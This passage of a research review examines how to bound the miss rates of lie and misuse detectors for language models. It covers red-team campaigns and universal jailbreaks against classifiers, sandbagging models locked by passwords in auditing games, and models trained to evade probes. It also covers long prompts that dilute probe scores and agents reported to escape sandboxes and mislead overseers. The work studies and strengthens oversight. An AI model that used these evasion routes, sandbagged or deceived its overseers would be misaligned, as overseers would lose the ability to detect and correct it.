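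| Share of positives that are strategic (π) | Highest possible miss rate on those, if m = 5% | Positives needed, with no misses, to bound it at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 29 |
| 50% | 10% | 59 |
| 20% | 25% | 149 |
| 10% | 50% | 299 |
| 5% | 100% | 598 |

The last column uses the zero-miss formula at 95% confidence and assumes that the positives are independent draws from the mixture. A mixed set can still be useful if the tester knows π. For example, a set of 598 positives with π = 5% contains about 30 strategic ones, roughly as many as a test with only strategic positives would need. The tester doesn't have to know which ones they are if the detector misses none of the 598.

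But nobody knows π for the existing test sets. If it is zero, no number of positives gives any bound on s.

The same arithmetic applies to any minority of cases, but most minorities are easier to deal with than strategic falsehoods, which nobody can pick out. In FIBS, the data set on which Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes, only 5.5% of transcripts include written reasoning. If the share is the same among the falsehoods, a probe with a 5% miss rate on FIBS could miss 91% of the falsehoods that came with reasoning. Researchers can check for this by picking out the transcripts with reasoning and counting their misses separately.

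### When the labels are wrong

Even if everyone agrees on a definition, some labels will be wrong. Suppose a test set has 1,000 examples labelled positive, of which 100 are harmless, and the detector misses 90 of the 900 real positives, a true miss rate of 10%. If the detector correctly flags none of the harmless examples, the tester counts 190 misses and reports 19%. If it flags all 100, perhaps because the cue that misled the labeller also triggers the detector, the tester counts only 90 misses and reports 9%.

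Harmless cases among the positives therefore can't make a detector look much better than it is. If a share ε of the positives are harmless, the true miss rate is at most the measured one divided by 1 − ε, which is the previous formula with π = 1 − ε. For example, if 10% of the positives are harmless and the measured miss rate is 5%, the true miss rate is at most 5.6%.

Positives missing from the test set can distort the estimated miss rate far more. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a constructed example in which a medical test catches 80% of ill people. Researchers compare it with a reference test that never gives a false positive but finds only half of the ill. If the two tests make independent errors, the new test still appears to catch 80%. If they tend to miss the same people, with a correlation of 0.4, it appears to catch 96%.

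The reference test finds 100 of 200 ill people, and the new test catches 96 of those 100. The new test catches only 64 of the 100 that the reference misses, but nobody counts those 100 people, so its miss rate appears to be 4% when it is actually 20%. When the same test is compared with a second reference that wrongly labels some healthy people as ill, it appears to catch only 51% of ill people.

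Statisticians have ways to correct for an imperfect reference, but the usual ones assume independent errors. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several of them on simulated data with correlated errors, and all performed poorly.

Lies among the cases labelled honest cause a different problem, because they push the threshold up. MASK checks each reply against a single statement. In one scenario, a visitor asks whether church staff know of any rodents in the building. The model admitted that they did, so MASK labelled the reply honest, although the model also invented a pest-control service and said the rodents stayed away from the sanctuary. Smith and colleagues had a language model read whole transcripts, and it often found lies in ones that MASK labelled honest. When they checked by hand, they frequently agreed with it. They add that such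 errors matter less for MASK's original purpose of comparing models' honesty.

Suppose an operator sets a detector's threshold using 1,000 supposedly honest transcripts, 50 of which contain lies, and the detector scores every lie above every honest reply. For a 1% false-alarm rate, the operator allows ten alarms on this set, and all ten are triggered by lies. The threshold is therefore above the scores of the other 40 lies, and the detector will miss about 80% of new lies with similar scores. With a threshold set on honest replies alone, it would catch nearly all of them.

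### Looking for better positives

A model's chain of thought sometimes states an intention to deceive, and Smith and colleagues accept that this is usually enough to label the case as deceptive. They think labelling cases this way is sound for current models, which struggle to carry out complicated deceptions without writing out their reasoning. But it labels a deception as honest whenever the model doesn't write down its intention, much as the typhoid reference misses half of the people who are ill. A probe that responds to talk about deception would do well on a test with these labels and could still miss every unwritten deception. Later models may also do more of their reasoning within a single step, write it in code or reason without words.

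Smith and colleagues initially hoped that model organisms would avoid the problem, but concluded that testers still have to check what each organism believes. Training a model on many documents that treat a false claim as true only sometimes implants the belief. Checking for the belief is even harder if training also teaches the model to hide it. Smith and colleagues suggested choosing beliefs that affect more than what the model says about itself, as Cooney and colleagues later did with their gender organisms.

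Agents that use software tools may provide better evidence, because their actions can contradict their words. But natural behaviour also has more possible explanations, and Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that the models of 2025 never deceived strategically in natural settings. That now looks less certain. Hollinsworth and colleagues point to several incidents in 2026 in which agents escaped their sandboxes, broke into other organisations' systems and tried to mislead people, apparently aware that their overseers would object. These incidents are the best candidates so far for trustworthy positives, but there are too few to form a test set, and it remains uncertain what the agents believed.

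One of Smith and colleagues' proposals avoids labelling individual lies. Two equally skilled players compete in a game that rewards lying, and only one of them has a lie detector. If that player wins clearly more than half of the games, the detector must be providing useful information, but that information may not be about lies. In the party game Werewolf, for example, players with the werewolf role have more reason to lie, so a detector could help just by recognising the role. The win rate also doesn't measure the detector's miss rate.

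### Aiming at known falsehoods instead

Another reply is to look for statements that the model believes are false rather than label deception, which removes the need to establish why the model made them. Hollinsworth and colleagues go further with FIBS, whose falsehoods a reader can recognise from the transcript alone. In one example, a tool reports that an account is on hold and the assistant tells the customer that the account is in good standing. Their rules also stipulate that a false statement made in role-play still counts as false, whatever the character's reasons for lying.

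Hollinsworth and colleagues then audited the labels with the statistics used earlier for misses. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, read a new random sample from each of the data set's 28 families (its sources or topics) and gave its own verdicts. They used another model where Fable's safety filters intervened. The claim tested for each family was that Fable would disagree with at most 5% of the labels if it read every row. To have 95% confidence in all the claims together, they divided the 5% chance of error by 29. A family with no disagreements would then need a sample of 125 rows, instead of the 59 needed for a single claim.

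Every family passed except DolusChat, where Fable disagreed with 5 of 299 labels, one more than the test allowed. Hollinsworth and colleagues removed those five rows, but at the same rate, about 130 other wrong labels would remain among the family's 8,000 rows. They estimate that 0.74% of labels across FIBS are wrong (95% interval 0.57% to 0.99%), far below the quarter of labels that changed on review in Hopkins and colleagues' work. Even if all the errors were among the rows labelled as falsehoods, they could raise a 5% miss rate only to about 5.1%.

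All these figures measure disagreement with Fable, which is a language model. Other language models had already filtered the labels, and Claude models wrote or checked some of the rows. If these models make the same mistakes as Fable, the audit would have counted those mistakes as agreement. The filtering also cut the pool from 455,899 rows to 208,145 before the audit, so the low error rate applies to rows whose labels were clear enough to pass. Fable judged whether a statement was false given the conversation, not whether the model being probed would believe it was false.

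Smith and colleagues had expected this kind of difficulty. A model can repeat a falsehood by reflex or come to believe it because of a prompt, so the obstacles they described still apply, though less severely. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that they avoid many of these problems but not all.

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, also define lies as statements the model believes to be false. Samuel Marks, a member of that group, replied publicly to Smith and colleagues. He recommended their paper and said his own progress had been slow for the reasons they gave, but he remained optimistic. He thinks experiments can establish whether a model believes many, though not all, factual statements. If models say things they believe are false, he expects researchers to be able to detect it. His view is a good reason to keep working on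 detectors of falsehood, but it doesn't provide the missing examples of strategic deception.

### What falsehoods leave out

A model can deceive people without saying anything false. If asked whether its code works, it could truthfully reply that every test it ran passed, without mentioning the tests it skipped. The FIBS audit counts such misleading answers as truthful. Anthropic likewise notes that a lie detector scores only assertions, so a model can conceal a great deal without triggering it.

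Suppose that 60% of deceptions include a known falsehood, and that a detector misses 5% of those and all of the other 40%. It then misses 43% of deceptions overall. Smith and colleagues suggest catching some of the missed cases by questioning the model afterwards and running the detector on its replies, since keeping up the deception may then require an outright lie.

Questioning works less well if the model's beliefs change with the character it is playing. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) cites the possibility that a model could deceive someone by switching to an ignorant character, so that no character says anything it believes to be false. Known falsehoods may also be easier to test than the lies that matter most. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* on a lie-detection contest notes that the lies often concerned facts a judge could check without understanding the model's goals.

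A model can also be dangerous without deceiving anyone. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that probes which depend on a conflict between what a model believes and what it says will miss a model that sincerely thinks its harmful behaviour is good. Even a perfect lie detector would not flag such a model when it said it had answered truthfully.

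## The case for testing by deliberate attack

Counting misses and calibrating a threshold both treat positives as random draws from a population. But people who misuse a model can see when a request fails, change it and try again, and only the attempts that work matter to them. Researchers who test detectors by attacking them therefore want to know how much effort it takes to find a miss, and regard the average miss rate as the wrong target.

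Laboratories mostly judge misuse detectors by deliberate attack, partly because they can hire people with skills like those of real attackers and because misuse is easier to label than deception. With deception, the adversary would be the model itself, so testers first have to build a deceptive model.

### Effort instead of an average

If a detector misses each attempt with probability m, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of t attempts gets through is

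1 − (1 − m)ᵗ

According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), an attempt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. If it works 0.1% of the time, the chance is about one in three.

Two detectors with the same average miss rate can differ greatly in how well they withstand repeated attempts. Suppose both miss 20% of attempts. The first misses every attempt at two harmful requests out of ten and catches every attempt at the other eight, so an attacker gains nothing by trying again. The second misses a random 20% of attempts at each request, so after 49 tries almost every request has got through. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they tested how often Llama 2 models complied with harmful requests. Under most settings, about 20% of single tries succeeded, but the share of requests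 that succeeded at least once in 49 tries varied widely.

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the company's first system of this kind cut the average success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. When Anthropic then offered rewards for breaking the system, someone found a universal jailbreak, a strategy that works across many harmful questions. The 4.4% average is a poor guide to how often an attacker with that strategy would succeed. Google's Gemini probes also missed some kinds of attack prompt far more often than others, and an attacker can choose the kinds they miss most.

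*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could estimate risk from the effort red-teamers need to get past safeguards. Red-teamers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long they take. Let E(r) be the number of days it takes to get r requests past the safeguards, and Q the number of requests a novice would make per day without safeguards. An attacker who would have needed r/Q days without safeguards needs r/Q + E(r) days with them for the same chance of success.

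Suppose a harmful project takes 100 requests at five a day, or 20 days. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the project takes 80 days. If half of potential attackers would spend 20 days on it but only one in ten would spend 80, the safeguards deter four-fifths of those who would otherwise finish. The detector's miss rate affects this result only through E(r).

### Anthropic's two-stage system under attack

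Constitutional Classifiers++ is the two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues ran on Claude traffic. When its linear probe passes an exchange to the second classifier, the system decides on a weighted sum of both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A harmful exchange that scores low on the probe never reaches the second stage, so the whole system misses at least as many harmful exchanges as the probe's screening does.

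The system flagged 0.05% of all queries. Anthropic describes this as the system's refusal rate on harmless queries. The figure also includes any real attacks that were flagged, but these are presumably too rare to make much difference.

To test the system, Cunningham and colleagues offered rewards of up to $35,000 for strategies that got detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got harmful answers to at least six of the eight. In about 1,736 hours, red-teamers found one such vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. The table compares this campaign with campaigns against three other systems.

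| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

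Attacks also test parts of a system that detector error counts don't cover. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through, no matter how good the classifier was.

### Why the discovery rate isn't a miss rate

One vulnerability in 198,000 queries is a count of strategies divided by a count of queries, so it does not mean the miss rate is 0.0005%. If red-teamers sent 1,000 harmful queries and 100 got harmful answers, the miss rate would be 10%. The discovery rate would still be zero if no strategy worked on more than five of the eight questions.

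Many of the queries may not have been positives. Cunningham and colleagues counted every query from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, a rule meant to exclude people using the access for something else. Someone looking for a weakness may also send many harmless queries, and the model may decline some harmful ones even without the classifiers.

The queries also depend on one another. The red-teamers sent 198,000 in 1,736 hours, or almost two a minute, so many were probably automated or slight variations on earlier ones. Sending each query twice would have halved the discovery rate without making the system any safer.

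Finding only one vulnerability would be weak evidence of improvement even if the queries had been independent. At the oldest system's discovery rate, 198,000 queries would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Dependence between queries would probably make such a low count more likely.

Cunningham and colleagues report something closer to a miss rate. When they tested a probe for Claude Sonnet 4 on their recorded red-team exchanges, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. But because the exchanges were already recorded, nobody could revise an attack after seeing how the probe responded.

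### What a failed search supports

One successful attack proves that a detector can miss, however the attacker found it. A failed search shows only that those particular people found no attack with the resources and time they had. In about 1,700 hours, nobody in the reward programme found a strategy that worked against the probe-based system on all eight questions.

Attacks on the two exchange classifiers run in sequence show why those qualifications matter. Participants in the reward programme sent 569,000 queries without finding a strategy that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

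A failed search could give a statistical bound if it sampled attackers independently instead of queries. Suppose a developer could draw 59 people at random from the attackers it worries about and give each of them 40 hours to try to evade the detector. If none succeeded, the developer could say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of such people would succeed in 40 hours. A 5% success rate would still mean about 50 successes among 1,000 attackers, and any of those 50 could share the method with everyone else. The bound also wouldn't apply to attackers who spent 400 hours.

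Developers can't sample real attackers at random, so Clymer and colleagues require a red team that should outperform them. Its members must be more skilled on average than the novices the developer is worried about, have at least the same resources, and be paid well for succeeding. The time they take should then underestimate the time a novice would need. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also gives the red team extra advantages, because a real attacker might try much harder than the red team does. It recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, so they are less likely to share blind spots.

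After release, many more people look for weaknesses, and some publish what they find. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep working, with access to the methods in circulation, and the developer to fix serious problems within a month. In one of their simulations, a universal jailbreak suddenly appears and the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable level. However, they call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and they say the argument is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests, because the developer would have no time to respond. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* likewise says that red-teaming can measure how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, but that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

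How far a failed search should change anyone's mind depends on how likely it was to find a weakness that existed.

### Why the binomial and conformal bounds lapse

The binomial bound requires independent draws from the population the claim covers. Suppose a detector misses every request of one unusual kind, which makes up 1 in 1,000 of the test population, and catches everything else. A random test of 1,000 positives has a 37% chance of including none of that kind, which would give an upper bound of 0.3%. That bound is correct, since the miss rate in the test population is 0.1%, but an attacker who discovers the unusual kind can evade the detector every time.

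Conformal calibration relies on a new positive's score being equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of held-out scores. That stops being true when someone revises a request until it raises no alarm, because the final version always scores below the threshold. If the detector misses 5% of random positives, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one miss, and an attacker who learns from each failure may do better. The attempts also aren't exchangeable, because later ones respond to earlier ones.

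Adding successful attacks to the held-out set and recalibrating doesn't restore the guarantee. The new threshold may catch the old attacks, but the next attacker will adapt to it. Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular human red-teaming alongside automated tests, because developers can overfit a system to a fixed set of test cases.

### Red teams against blue teams

For deception, the proposed counterpart is a game between a red team and a blue team, like the one Cooney and colleagues describe. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports one such game, involving researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. The red team trained five models, and the blue team had to work out which were deceptive. Two were sandbaggers, which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, but two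 had quirks that might cause false alarms.

In the first phase the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes much like those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It caught one sandbagger, but it judged all three benign models to be sandbagging and cleared the other sandbagger, Cedar, reporting that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly.

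The probes had given Cedar high deception scores on many of the tests. The blue team didn't trust these scores, partly because the probes also raised false alarms on benign models and didn't work on the second sandbagger. So people can miss a deceptive model even when their detector has flagged it.

The outcome also depended on how hard each side tried. In a trial game, the red team made only a token effort and the blue team spent 40 person-hours. The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers and flagged none of the three benign models. In the final game, the blue team ran out of time before it could train the second sandbagger on the test where that model underperformed. Taylor and colleagues later trained the model on a single worked example, and its score rose by 35 percentage points, which they think would have revealed the sandbagging.

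Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one blue team are too few for any statistical guarantee. Even if the blue team had caught both sandbaggers in the final game, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would have been 78%. That calculation assumes the two models were independent, but both came from Llama 3.3 70B.

Many researchers still see such games as the best test available. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) describes a meeting of about 25 researchers. One group there considered around 30 ways to evaluate lie detectors and gave the highest rating to a game in which one team trains a model to carry out a secret deceptive task without alerting the other team's monitor. Another group proposed that testers report which kind of attack a monitor withstood instead of a pass or fail.

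Taylor and colleagues didn't let the red team train its models against detectors that read activations. Such training can change a detector's miss rate. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that the detector's accuracy helped determine whether the model became honest or learned to evade the detector. A bound measured before such training therefore doesn't carry over to the retrained model. Even so, only two of the 16 votes at the workshop were for requiring a test of this kind in research on deception detectors, and nine were for dropping the idea. Several participants considered it a separate research question, too large for every new method to answer.

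### Comparing one campaign with another

Critics object that results can't be compared when they depend on who attacked, for how long and for what reward. For example, before the last two Anthropic campaigns in the table, Cunningham and colleagues raised the top reward, gave participants sample questions with grading criteria, and replaced four of the eight target questions. These changes may have made vulnerabilities easier to find, which would make the newer systems look worse. They also stopped charging queries against participants' credits, which may have encouraged more queries per vulnerability and made the newer systems look better. Nobody can tell from the totals how much each change affected the results.

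How the systems compare also depends on the measure. The second and third systems had almost the same discovery rate per query, but red-teamers took less time on average to find a vulnerability in the third.

Chouldechova and colleagues agree that many published comparisons are unsound but argue that a comparison can be meaningful if it meets two conditions. First, both figures must estimate comparable quantities. Comparing success on a single try with success on at least one of 392 tries is like comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another.

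The second condition is that each test measures what it claims to. In one collection of supposedly harmful prompts, ten were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break them in only one case. The grader can distort a comparison as well. If a is the true success rate of the attacks, the measured rate is on average

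measured rate = (share of successes recognised) × a + (share of failures counted as successes) × (1 − a)

Suppose half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, it correctly counts 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it correctly counts 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures, so the measured rate is 60%. The second system looks much weaker, although the two are equally safe.

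Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend defining the attackers' goals, resources and criteria for success precisely, and reporting the grader's errors separately for each system. A laboratory could also test both systems at the same time, assigning red-teamers to them at random and giving everyone the same questions and pay.

A developer that only has to decide whether to release one system can use the approach of Clymer and colleagues, which compares the time its red team needed with the time attackers would be willing to spend. The developer doesn't need an earlier campaign for comparison, but it has to take the second figure from expert judgement.

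## Does a miss rate measured on one kind of case hold for another?

Counting a detector's misses on role-play lies can give a sound bound on its miss rate for such lies, but the operator wants a bound for the deception or misuse that occurs in deployment. People who count misses or calibrate thresholds on test cases therefore need to show how those cases relate to the ones in deployment, and sceptics doubt that anyone can.

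### What can be proved

Two links hold for any detector with a fixed threshold, however it works. The first uses the total-variation distance d between the populations. To find d, take any set of cases, compare its share of the test positives with its share of the deployment positives, and choose the set for which the difference is largest. Identical populations have d = 0, and populations with nothing in common have d = 1. The cases that the detector misses are one such set, so

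deployment miss rate ≤ test miss rate + d

The other link uses a ratio. If no kind of case is more than w times as common in deployment as in the test, the missed cases can't be either, so

deployment miss rate ≤ w × test miss rate

With w = 10, a test miss rate of 1% gives a bound of 10%.

Suppose 90% of test positives are role-play lies and 10% are concealments, while in deployment the split is 60% to 40%. Suppose also that cases of each kind are alike in the test and in deployment. Then d is 0.3 and w is 4. If the detector misses 2% of test positives, the first formula gives 2% + 30% = 32% and the second gives 4 × 2% = 8%. The deployment miss rate could be 8%, because if every test miss is a concealment, the detector misses 20% of concealments, which make up 40% of deployment positives. At a test miss rate of 15%, the formulas give 45% and 60%, so the first gives the tighter bound.

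The ratio w also multiplies the sampling error. If a detector catches all 59 test positives, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 5%, which becomes 50% if w is 10. To get back to 5%, the tester needs a bound of 0.5% on the test population, which takes 598 positives with no misses.

If a kind of case is absent from the test, w is infinite and the second formula gives no bound. The first still limits how much the overall miss rate can rise. If the new kind makes up 5% of deployment positives and the rest match the test, the rise is at most five percentage points, though the detector could miss every case of the new kind.

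These are worst cases. A detector that gave long and short prompts the same spread of scores would miss the same share of both, even though d is 1 because no prompt is both long and short. The miss rate depends only on the scores, so whether it transfers depends on the detector as well as on the cases. But comparing the scores would require positives from deployment, and anyone who had those could count the misses directly.

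### Weighted conformal calibration

Conformal calibration has a version for populations that differ in a known way. Each held-out positive gets a weight, called a density ratio, which is how common such cases are in deployment divided by how common they are in the test. The new case gets a weight in the same way. The operator then uses the highest held-out score t for which

(weight of held-out positives scoring below t + weight of the new case) / (weight of all these cases together) ≤ target

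With equal weights, the left side is k/(n + 1), as before.

For the nine held-out scores used earlier (12, 25, 31, 40, 48, 55, 63, 78 and 90) and a target of 20%, the threshold without weights is 25. If the two lowest scores belong to concealments, and concealments have a density ratio three times that of the other cases, those two scores get weight 3 and the others get weight 1. When the new case has weight 1, a threshold of 25 gives (3 + 1)/14, or 29%, which is above the target, while a threshold of 12 gives 1/14, or 7%. When the new case is a concealment, a threshold of 25 gives 38% and a threshold of 12 gives 19%. In both cases, the operator has to lower the threshold to 12.

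Uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size. If 20 of 1,000 held-out positives are of a kind that makes up half of deployment positives, the weighted set is equivalent to about 78 equally weighted cases under the usual formula.

The main obstacle is that nobody has these density ratios for deception or misuse. In many other applications, people can estimate them from unlabelled deployment data because they only need to know how the inputs as a whole have changed. Here the ratios concern only positives, and the deployment positives are hidden among a vast number of harmless cases. Comparing all traffic with the test positives would mostly measure how often harmless conversations resemble the test positives. If a deployment positive were of a kind absent from the test, its weight would be infinite, so no threshold would meet the target and the detector would have to flag the case whatever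 its score.

### Lies of an unseen kind

In 2025 Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies from openly available models, sorted by type of lie. Existing detectors systematically failed on some types, especially when the transcript alone didn't reveal the lie, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

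Goyal and colleagues used the same data to train small neural-network probes on four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the training examples, a user wanted to know whether a statement was true, and a system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. They used at least 5,000 transcripts from each model, covering roughly 450 statements, and no statement appeared in both the training and test sets. With all the data and full access to the model, the probes had an AUROC of 0.99 on new statements.

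On other types of lie, the average AUROC was 0.67. In one type, the model falsely denied knowing an answer when the user had stated a harmful purpose. In another, it gave such a user a different answer from its usual one. The AUROC for this second type was 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. If the scores of positives and negatives followed normal distributions with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 would miss 17% of positives at a 1% false-alarm rate, and one with an AUROC of 0.67 would miss 96%.

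Beyond about 560 training transcripts, adding more slightly lowered AUROC on the new types, while AUROC on the trained type kept rising. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes partly learn traces of the instruction to lie. On Llama, the drop was smallest for a persuasion game in which the system prompt can also tell the model to lie. Bad labels may explain some of the rest, since Smith and colleagues doubted whether wrong answers given to would-be attackers are lies.

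A probe's performance on a different kind of case can fall below chance. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained linear probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, an openly available Google model, using three data sets of 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive examples each. The first had factual questions with an instruction to lie or be honest, the second had role-play, and the third had answers from MASK that contradict the model's apparent belief. The table gives AUROCs for the largest model.

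| Trained on | Tested on factual questions | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.15 means that the honest answer scored higher than the deceptive one in 85% of pairs. Reversing the scores would produce a good detector, but the operator would need labelled examples of the new kind to know that the scores should be reversed. Moving each probe to the layer that worked best for the new data didn't help.

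Kumar also found that the model had answered correctly in 29–41% of the "deceptive" factual examples, even though it had been told to lie. On the two model sizes checked, the probes distinguished these correct answers from honest examples as well as they distinguished successful lies from honest examples. The probes were evidently detecting the instruction to lie or an intention to follow it, which makes their poor transfer less surprising.

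Kumar argues that deception isn't a single direction in activation space, partly because the direction along which activations vary most gives an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. This is weak evidence, because a linear probe also uses a single direction and reached at least 0.998 on the same data. The transfer results are better evidence that the three data sets don't share a direction.

Hopkins and colleagues found a similar gap in fine-tuned language models that detect lies by reading transcripts rather than activations. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings from eight model families, then trained Gemma 3 on half of the lie types and tested it on the other half. Training raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types it covered. On unseen types, AUROC levelled off at 0.70–0.75, barely above what the same model achieved when simply asked.

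Transfer seemed to depend on how similar the cases looked. Training on cases where a model denied one kind of ability helped detect deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Wrong labels could explain part of the gap, because review changed about a quarter of them, and 46% in a setting about models favouring their own earlier output. However, the much larger Qwen3-235B reached 0.98–0.99 on these data with a simple prompt and no training. So most of the lies were detectable from the text, and the narrow training had failed to teach the smaller model how to detect them.

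A probe's performance also depends on the pair of honest and deceptive instructions used to train it. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the training facts, the layer and the tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, and none of the other three factors explained more than 2.7%.

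Natarajan and colleagues then wrote pairs for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing and concealment, and tested them on ten data sets. The usual pair, which asks the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best pair for each data set averaged 0.797, but that figure is optimistic because the researchers picked the best pair using results on the same data. One data set had only 54 examples, so an AUROC near 0.5 on it would have a standard error of about 0.08.

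Probes trained and tested on the same data set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten data sets. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the examples, but the probes needed labelled examples from the same data set to find it. Natarajan and colleagues recommend a separate probe for each expected threat, which is sensible but doesn't bound the miss rate for an unexpected one.

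Most of this evidence consists of AUROCs, and the miss rates could be worse than the normal curves suggest. *AgentDecept* (2026) is a benchmark of deception by agents that use tools. Its researchers replayed the transcripts of a Gemini agent through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model for signs of falsification. The AUROC was 0.979. Under the normal curves, the probe would miss 29% of positives at a 1% false-alarm rate, but it missed 81%. At 2% false alarms it missed 43%. (The false-alarm rates are per neutral turn and the misses are per task, so the comparison is rough.)

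### The Gemini probes on long prompts

For misuse, the best evidence comes from prompts of different lengths. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their Gemini probes on short prompts because training on long ones takes a lot of computing resources. To make long attacks, they added several software repositories to a harmful request, placing the request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Long harmless prompts built in a similar way averaged over 900,000 tokens.

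| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| Highest-scoring window of ten tokens (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
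| Attention probe, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

On short attacks alone, the linear probe would have had an upper bound of about 16%. It missed nearly all of the long ones.

Averaging over tokens causes this failure. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that each score 5, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. The average is 2 in a prompt of 200 tokens, but almost exactly −1 in one of 900,000. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight. Even if it gives each harmful token 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the request gets a tenth of the total weight in the long prompt, and the average is −0.4.

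Using the highest-scoring tokens avoids the dilution, but a long harmless prompt has hundreds of thousands of tokens that could score high by chance. On long prompts, the version in the table had a false-alarm rate of 7.8%, while a version with more scoring heads had a rate of 82%. The selected design kept both misses and false alarms low without training on long prompts. Training the attention probe on long prompts reduced its misses further but cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones.

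This is encouraging, because engineers who understood why the miss rate didn't transfer could fix the problem with a better design. They still needed long attacks to discover the problem and test the fix. The selected probe also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, and no detector did best on every kind of case.

The number of long attacks behind these figures is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues give it as 1,718 in one place and 436 in another, but most of the printed rates are multiples of 1 in 231. If there were 231 attacks, the selected probe missed seven, which gives a 95% upper bound of 5.6% on its miss rate. The bound would be higher if the same requests appeared in several positions, because those attacks wouldn't be independent.

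### Whether broader training data helps

Adding variety to the training data can help a lot when the new cases differ only in wording. Kumar had deceptive and honest answers written in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a poet and a formal academic. On the largest Gemma 3 model, these changes in style reduced ordinary probes to chance. Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the average AUROC on the other four to 0.983. But all of the lies came from instructions to lie, so the result doesn't show whether added variety helps with new kinds of deception.

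Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how well probes trained on some kinds of conversation work on others. The probes were trained to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, or replies that follow the user's instruction. Each target had four to six kinds of conversation, 14 in all, and language models wrote most of the training examples. Checkervarty compared probes trained on all the kinds with probes trained on all except the one being tested. Checkervarty also trained probes on a single kind and tested them on the others. The table gives the median results for synthetic and real examples.

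| Target | Share of the AUROC gain kept without the tested kind: synthetic, real | AUROC from one kind to the others: synthetic, real |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 95%, 95% | 0.98, 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 90%, 76% | 0.86, 0.75 |
| Reply follows the instruction | about 67%, 51% | 0.80, 0.59 |

With synthetic data, 7 to 11 examples of a kind were typically enough for half of the possible gain on that kind, whatever the target. The targets differed in how much examples of one kind helped with the others. More examples of the same kind are therefore a poor substitute for missing kinds, especially for a target like instruction following.

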